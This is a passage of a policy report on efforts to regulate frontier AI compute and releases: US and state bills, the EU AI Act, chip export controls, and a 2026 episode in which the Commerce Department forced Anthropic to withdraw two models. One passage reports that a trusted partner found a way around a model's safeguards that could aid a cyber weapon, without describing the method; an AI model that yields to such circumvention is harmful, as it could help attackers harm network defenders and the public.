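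Developers could also sue over the rules. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so they would decide for themselves what terms such as "advanced AI" mean. A later Congress could also cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, whereas creating the department might take 60 votes in the Senate.

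Finally, the department would need money every year. In 2007 Congress passed efficiency standards that would have phased out most traditional light bulbs. Four years later, opponents added a sentence to a spending bill that barred the Energy Department from using its funds to enforce them. The standards remained law but went unenforced for years. A similar sentence could stop a new AI department from inspecting data centers. License fees would protect the department only if the law let it spend them without yearly approval, and members of Congress rarely like to give up that control.

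## What earlier fights over compute rules show

No government has set a hard cap on the compute used for an AI model. But since late 2023, governments have required developers to report large training runs, tried to make them liable for what their largest models do, and limited how many AI chips other countries may buy. These are the closest precedents for strict compute rules. They suggest that rules pass only after any power to forbid is removed, that executive rules do not last long, that limits on foreigners pass more easily than limits at home, and that exemptions divide the opposition. Each lesson holds in only some of the cases.

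### Reporting duties, and the bills that went further

President Biden created the first American rule based on training compute in an executive order of October 30, 2023. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the speed Aguirre later proposed as a ceiling, also had to report. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and critics called this a misuse of emergency powers.

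The order placed very little burden on developers, since no known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed it. Even so, Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office, 448 days after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but had not finalized it.

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required much more of developers. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. An early version would have made developers certify their safety measures to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Wiener dropped the agency and the perjury clause that August, and limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. The final bill still required developers to be able to shut a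 model down. It also barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it and asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They included Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House Science Committee, and Ro Khanna, who now favors AI limits negotiated with China. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the amendments, concluded that the final bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

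Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but it mainly requires developers to publish information. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and every frontier developer must report serious incidents. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million. It does not let officials stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

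New York followed a similar path with a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the fines by 90 percent, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days. The law takes effect in January 2027.

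The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on all foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. The compromise put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test and secure them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global revenue and, as a last resort, order it to withdraw a model.

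These duties began in August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission no power to enforce them for another year. In July 2025, more than forty chief executives, including those of Mistral and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act's main rules, but a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. Four months later, the Commission proposed to delay the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, in most cases by up to 16 months. It did not propose to raise or suspend the compute threshold.

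### Congress and the state laws

Opponents of state AI laws also tried to block them all at once. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws to Trump's budget bill. Large technology companies supported the ban, while state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed it. Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money to get it past the Senate's limits on what a budget bill may contain.

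On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates senators' support for state regulation. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then backed out, leaving the ban without enough votes. Most of its supporters, including Cruz, then voted to remove it. After another attempt to pass a ban failed that December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

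Later drafts offered something in return for overriding state AI laws. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

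By September, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the Republican leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described terms that Senate aides and others had given to Reuters. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

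Neither draft has become law. But within fourteen months, negotiators had gone from offering nothing in return for overriding state laws to offering a federal power to block releases. Mild state laws may therefore matter more for the leverage they provide in federal negotiations than for what they require. A developer might accept a single, stricter federal law to replace many slightly different state ones, but only if the state laws were burdensome enough.

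### Limits on chips sent abroad

The Commerce Department has barred exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while around 120 other countries would each have a default limit of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centers. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would get none.

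The AI Diffusion Rule is the nearest thing to a compute cap that any government has issued, although it limited other countries' chip imports and left American developers free to use as many chips as they liked at home. Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule, and European officials complained that it limited some EU members but not others. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

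Trump's own limits on chip sales to China were no more stable. In April 2025 his administration in effect banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls, by requiring a licence. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration went on to approve very large sales to Chinese companies.

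Congress tried to set limits of its own. The GAIN AI Act, supported by Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat), would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included it in its defense bill in October 2025, but the final version left it out. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

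Supporters returned in 2026 with three bills. Faisal describes the terms as they stood on December 4:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips shipped abroad.
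- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including ASML's.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced all three bills earlier in the year, the Chip Security Act unanimously, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). By July, there was a move to add them to the defense bill, and Beijing had denounced them (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

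The bills gained urgency in November, after reports that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips and the former executive of spying, which Beijing denies. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Republican Speaker Mike Johnson saw "a developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

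On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott supported the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed to attach the measures to the defense bill.

| Case | What its sponsors first wanted | Main opponents | What passed | How long it lasted, to December 2026 |
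|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Republicans, business groups | The order as written | Under 15 months; revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Certified safety measures, liability, no unreasonably risky releases | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors, some Democrats in Congress | A softer bill, which Newsom vetoed | Never took effect |
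| California's SB 53 | Whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster | Trade groups | Those, plus safety frameworks and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No unreasonably risky releases; fines up to $30 million | Technology companies, investors | Disclosure; fines up to $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Duties on all foundation models | France, Germany, Italy | Heavier duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
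| Ban on state AI laws | Ten years without enforcement | State officials of both parties | Nothing; the Senate removed it 99–1 | Later drafts have not passed |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chip limits for about 120 countries | Nvidia, Oracle, European officials | The rule as written | Four months; never enforced |
| H20 ban | No unlicensed sales to China | Nvidia | The ban as written | About three months |
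| H200 sales | Nvidia's request to sell stronger chips | China critics in both parties | Licences, with a 25 percent cut for the government | Still allowed case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling |
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers first | Nvidia, the White House | Nothing; removed from the 2025 defense bill | Never took effect |
| Chip Security and AI Overwatch Acts | Tracking of exported chips; congressional control of exports | Nvidia, industry groups | Not yet passed | Awaiting the 2026 defense bill |

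### Losing the power to forbid

The two state laws are the best evidence that a rule can become law only after lawmakers remove its prohibitions. In each state, legislators approved a bill that would have prohibited some releases, but the governor accepted only a version without the prohibition. No American statute in the table lets officials stop a company from training or releasing a model in the United States.

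It is less clear that removing the prohibition made the difference. Newsom gave another reason for his veto, writing that SB 1047 singled out models for their size and cost, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Yet he signed SB 53, which has the same FLOP threshold. His stated reason may have been a polite cover for industry pressure. Or he may have thought a crude threshold was good enough for paperwork but not for liability, which would be a sensible distinction. His public statements are consistent with both explanations.

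Other things had also changed by 2025. Newsom had commissioned a report from academic experts, who recommended more transparency, and Congress had just tried and failed to override state AI laws. SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety frameworks after the experts reported, and the bill later lost a requirement for outside audits.

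The EU's law is a counterexample, since it passed with a power to withdraw models from the market. Other steps come before withdrawal, though, and the Commission has had little time to use the power. Export controls are a clearer counterexample, because a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China is an outright prohibition. Even there, negotiators have softened some terms. The MATCH Act would have banned ASML and other companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but Faisal reports that they would now need an American licence instead, which officials could still refuse.

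The lesson holds up better if it is narrowed to say that American legislators have so far given up the power to forbid when it would apply to American developers at home. Even this would no longer be true if the negotiators' September terms became law.

### Executive orders, and statutes that are still young

Biden's reporting duty, the AI Diffusion Rule and the H20 ban together lasted less than two years. Tsebelis's theory of veto players would predict this.

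But statutes have not yet proved more durable than executive orders. Biden's order lasted 448 days. By December 5, 2026, 432 days had passed since Newsom signed SB 53, which was still in force, so its total duration was unknown. It will probably last longer than Biden's order, because ending it would take either the legislature and the governor or an act of Congress, though Trump's lawyers could also persuade a court to strike it down.

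The October 2022 chip controls are the main exception among executive rules. They are more than four years old. Trump has weakened them but still keeps the best chips from China. White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton told Mollman and Feldman that America's most advanced chips must go to American innovators and "not Chinese shell companies". Both parties support the controls' basic aim, so Trump had no reason to revoke them just because Biden had issued them. Biden's reporting duty cost companies far less but lacked that support from both parties.

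An executive compute limit might therefore last if the other party also wanted it, but its details could still change in ways that matter to a company deciding whether to build a $10 billion data center. Nvidia's permitted sales to China changed at least three times in 2025 while the broad policy stayed in place.

### Foreign targets and American sellers

The case for aiming compute rules at foreigners looks strong in the chip bills. At the December 3 hearing, Scott said senators looking for bipartisanship had found it. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also wants to rein in AI development at home, but treated that as a separate fight for the next Congress.

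The scandal cannot explain all of this support, because the House committee had advanced the bills months earlier. Even the EU's threshold partly fits the pattern. When negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission thought it would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, both American.

The Diffusion Rule, the H20 ban and the GAIN AI Act all targeted foreign buyers, and all three failed. Although these buyers cannot vote in American elections, the companies that supply them can lobby. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, told Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill in 2025.

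How hard an American seller fights a rule probably depends on how much revenue it could lose. China provided about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the H20 ban. The company now tells investors to expect none, although Faisal reports that less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter. At that rate, Nvidia's sales to China are less than $10 billion a year, and the new bills might not affect all of them. By the rough estimate given earlier, a freeze on installed chips could cost the suppliers of the four biggest American buyers around $400 billion a year, about forty times as much. Success in restricting sales to China would therefore be weak evidence about the odds of a freeze at home.

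The bills may still fail. The Straits Times quoted Chris MacKenzie, whose advocacy group supports them, as saying that the remaining hurdle was winning over the White House. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump will have to sign a defense bill because he wants the money, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). In the same story, Brendan Steinhauser gives at least two of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

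West may be too confident, because the defense bill was unusually contentious this year. The House passed its version by only 216–212 in July, after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Trump had also said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him a voter identification bill. But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a provision in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate AI bill.

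Limits on foreigners could still make limits at home easier by creating the means to enforce them. The Chip Security Act would allow chips to be tracked through inspections, company statements or their own location signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and smaller companies may find tracking harder than Nvidia would. Still, legislators should probably have independent engineers test an industry's claim that a rule is impossible.

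Nvidia has since announced that it will require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can help the government audit where chips are. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. A future regulator that wanted to license American clusters could use similar technology, although the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad and does not regulate how their owners use them.

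The government can also use these legal tools on American companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models for almost three weeks. American developers might therefore regret not having opposed a power that Congress grants to restrict China.

### Whom an exemption wins over

Exemptions work well when they cover people who would otherwise organize against a rule. SB 53 requires only developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, so it is hard for a start-up to argue that the requirement will ruin it. The EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold left most European models outside the strictest tier, and France and Germany eventually accepted the law.

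A benefit for some companies can divide an industry in the same way. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for scarce chips, so Microsoft supported it while Nvidia opposed it. This split was not enough to get the act passed, because the White House sided with Nvidia. Dividing an industry helps only if the companies that remain opposed cannot win over a veto player by themselves.

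SB 1047 shows another limit of exemptions, which may do little for a company whose suppliers are not exempt. Nearly all start-ups were exempt from the bill because hardly any spend $100 million on a training run, but many founders and Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, still opposed it. Some founders built their products on models that Meta gives away, and they feared that Meta would stop releasing them if it could be liable for what others did with them.

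Exemptions can also create opponents. The Diffusion Rule let eighteen close allies buy chips freely but left out Poland, Switzerland and Israel, which gave their governments reason to complain. The distinction also did not help Nvidia, which wanted to sell to both groups. A percentage limit on research, such as Larsen and Dean's, avoids a list of favored countries or firms, but someone would still have to decide which developers count as frontier developers.

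### How much eleven cases can tell

The eleven cases are a small sample, and they are closely connected. Wiener wrote both California bills, and the final RAISE Act copied much of the second one. Newsom and Hochul decided the outcome of all three. Trump revoked Biden's order, dropped the Diffusion Rule, imposed and lifted the H20 ban, allowed H200 sales, and backed Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act. Any apparent pattern in executive rules may partly reflect one president's liking for deals.

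If rules like Biden's survived a change of party half the time, there would still be a one in four chance that Trump would remove both the reporting duty and the Diffusion Rule. The two removals are therefore weaker evidence that executive rules are fragile than their speed and drama suggest, though the theory of veto players gives an independent reason to expect that fragility.

The reasons for several outcomes are also in dispute. The Trump administration said it dropped the Diffusion Rule because the rule was too complex and would harm relations with dozens of countries. Nvidia's lobbying may have mattered more, or Trump may have disliked the rule because it was Biden's. A simpler cap might have survived if complexity was the problem, but it would have failed too if the problem was Nvidia's losses.

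None of these rules put a hard cap on developers, so the cases probably understate the opposition a cap would face. Companies fought hard over laws whose largest fines were a few million dollars, and a low cap could destroy products worth billions. But some of the cases may also overstate how hard it would be to enact a cap now. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but its chief executive now proposes shared limits on superintelligence. Khanna has moved in the same direction. Past votes cannot show how many others have changed their minds since.

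Congress will soon settle the last of the eleven cases when it votes on the defense bill, though even that result may be hard to interpret. At the hearing, Banks accused Huang of now supporting the kind of limit that Nvidia had lobbied against a year earlier. If the bills pass because Nvidia no longer has much to lose in China, their passage will not show that Congress can overcome the company's opposition when it has a lot to lose.

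## How the US government gained control over model releases without a licensing law

No act of Congress lets officials license AI models, but in June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted a new model at officials' request. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, he pointed out that the public still did not know which models the system covered or who had seen its rules.

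### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared the oversight they wanted to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs. A draft executive order in May ruled out mandatory approval and proposed a voluntary review of up to 90 days. Trump shelved that draft, then on June 2 signed a version that cut the review to 30 days.

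*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as signed and published in the Federal Register, requires the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. It contains no FLOP threshold. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and may choose those partners together with officials.

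Under one clause, this section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under another, agencies keep the powers they already have by law, so the Commerce Department was still free to use its export powers, and did so ten days later.

Early readers disagreed about what the order would lead to. The think tank CSIS called it light-touch (*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the rejection of licensing, but warned that classified tests could still produce "a de facto gatekeeping regime" that favors established companies (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026).

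On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the different reasons the two sides gave for the letter. David Sacks, speaking for the government's side, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had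 revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

According to S&P Global, Under Secretary Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, later told lawmakers that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the facts murky three days after the letter, and officials have since released little to clarify them.

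The government began to ease its restrictions on June 26, when Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had by then promised to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. On June 30, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic restored access to both on July 1.

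No one has reported that OpenAI received such a letter. But on the same day, June 26, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman told users this was "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

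### What the government has kept secret

Officials said they finished the voluntary framework by the order's August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the document published. Large AI companies had already read it, but most open-source developers had not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

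The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on September 1, Allen (2026) wrote in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Later that month, the government reached an agreement with the group over the documents. It then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

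The refusal, dated October 30 and reported in early November, came with a list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) described the list. The framework itself is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages date from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release, to September 17, eleven weeks after Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic.

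Those dates are the best public evidence that officials were running a continuing system and not just improvising in an emergency. Protect Democracy had asked for records identifying the system's legal basis, and in the list the government pointed to a draft executive order from May. The order that Trump signed cites only the Constitution and "the laws of the United States", without naming a law.

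Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what would happen to a developer that refused. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that a voluntary review leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part. Conner argues that the letter to Anthropic closed that gap by showing every other company what might happen if it declined. OpenAI may also have cooperated because it wanted government contracts or shared the security concerns. But according to Stratfor, it opposed making such government vetting permanent, which suggests that it felt some pressure.

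An ordinary license would treat developers better in some ways, because applicants can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal a refusal. Without one, a developer outside the favored group cannot even find out whether its next model is covered.

### Could the same powers reach chips and training?

The administration controlled who could use finished models. A compute cap, a cluster licence or a pause would have to control what American companies do with chips in their own data centers, and the existing laws are much less suited to that.

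The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export sensitive goods, software and technology. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, under the "deemed export" rule. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

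*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identified two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce stretched that rule to cover every foreign national.

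The main legal question is whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. A model's weights are clearly technology, but they stay on the company's servers. An answer might count as an export if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, such as hacking software. Access alone is the hardest to treat as an export, because Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not one. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

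Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it.

Export law could still interfere with training. If Commerce sent a developer a letter requiring a license to share weights with foreign nationals, many of its researchers could no longer work on its newest model. A president who wanted a pause could use such a letter to cause serious delays within a day. But a developer with enough American citizens and permanent residents could continue training. Rozenshtein also notes that the rule might exclude some of the people needed to make the model safe. Export controls also do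 not limit how many chips an American company can install in an American data center.

They are weaker still against open-weight models. Export rules exempt material that is already public, and developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company that expected a letter might publish sooner.

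**Emergency economic powers.** Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Biden's 2023 executive order relied on this law in planning to require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. A president could go further and bar those customers from using American clusters.

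The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a poor fit for a training run by an American company on its own chips. A president might claim that foreign investors' stakes in some frontier developers are enough of a foreign interest for the law to apply, but courts would probably be skeptical. IEEPA also forbids restrictions on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. And in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, a warning against reading its broad language too generously.

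The **Defense Production Act** comes closest to giving the president power over compute. Biden used its information-gathering provisions for his reporting rule, but it also lets a president put defense orders ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. In 1951, during the Korean War, the Truman administration used it to ration steel, copper and aluminum among manufacturers. A president could try to ration AI chips similarly, or to reserve much of a company's cluster for defense work, leaving less for training new models.

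However, the president can use the Defense Production Act to control the distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, that national defense depends on it, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. These conditions fit a chip shortage much better than a fear of superintelligence. Congress wrote the law to increase production for defense. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

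| Power | What it reaches most easily | Chips and training inside the US | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Chips and weights sent abroad; foreign nationals who handle weights | Only indirectly, by excluding foreign staff | Using a model remotely may not be an export |
| Emergency economic powers | Foreign customers of American clusters | Hardly at all, unless a foreign interest is involved | Needs a foreign threat; exempts informational materials |
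| Defense Production Act | Priority for defense orders; reporting | Possibly, by allocating chips or cluster time | Designed for shortages, and needs periodic renewal |

A president could therefore probably stop a release for a few weeks, and could disrupt training at a particular company. A lasting cap on domestic compute would need a much more ambitious reading of the Defense Production Act or a new statute.

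### The likely court challenges

Anthropic complied with the June letter, but one of its customers, a start-up called Legion LegalTech with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the export law and the emergency-powers law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). A week later the government withdrew the requirement, which gave it a good argument that the judge had nothing left to stop. When the government reverses itself this quickly, courts may never rule on whether it acted lawfully.

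Agencies normally have to consult the public before making a rule, and judges can strike down arbitrary decisions. But Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from both public consultation and ordinary judicial review. A challenger has to argue that the Commerce Department went entirely beyond its powers or violated the Constitution, either of which is harder to prove than arbitrariness.

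In a separate dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for criticism, that Anthropic had been denied a fair process, and that the label was arbitrary (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's entire justification was a four-page memo, most of it written after the fact or since abandoned. Yet Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that officials had acted wholly outside their powers, and challengers to an export letter would probably need that kind of claim.

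**Major questions.** Under the major-questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. A national compute cap would surely qualify. None of the three laws mentions AI training, and the bill on remote access suggests that Congress doubts the existing powers are very broad. The government would argue that courts should give a president more discretion on national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine should not apply to national security, but three of the justices who struck down the tariffs applied it to an emergency law anyway, so a multi-year pause based on the existing laws would be legally risky.

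**Free speech.** In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this unconstitutionally restrained the publication of source code. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the question stayed open. It is equally unclear whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) advised building speech protections into any licensing system either way. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thought recent rulings had left the government little room to regulate open-weight models.

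Limits on compute should be easier to defend than limits on publication, because they regulate the use of machines regardless of what a model later writes. A developer could still challenge a special tax on training compute by comparing it to Minnesota's tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. The Pentagon lost because it had punished one company for its opinions, a problem that a general cap would at least avoid.

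A statute would answer the major-questions objection and most of the procedural ones, but not the free-speech claims. Litigation also takes longer than sending a letter, and Lin's judgment came six months after the Pentagon acted. In April an appeals court had refused to suspend a Pentagon declaration against Anthropic while litigation continued, describing the harm as "a relatively contained risk" to one company's finances (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

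### Whether the episode made companies want a law

The events of June are encouraging in one respect for supporters of compute limits. The administration most hostile to AI regulation took a widely used product off the market within hours, and the company obeyed. The usual committees, filibusters and lobbying did not stand in the way. A president convinced of an immediate danger could act without waiting for Congress.

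But Lutnick used the same discretion to end the controls with another letter. The restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days and OpenAI waited 12 for its clearance, both about as long as the 14-day wait that Anthropic later imposed on itself. To achieve what its supporters want, a compute limit has to last for years and apply equally to rivals. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities when it acted against Anthropic, and Hegseth celebrated the move as vindication in his dispute with the company.

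People with very different views of regulation criticized the method. The free-market R Street Institute asked whether Washington now had a "kill-switch" for every AI company with a software flaw. A supporter of oversight, writing in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, complained that the shutdown had hurt the people defending computer networks, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

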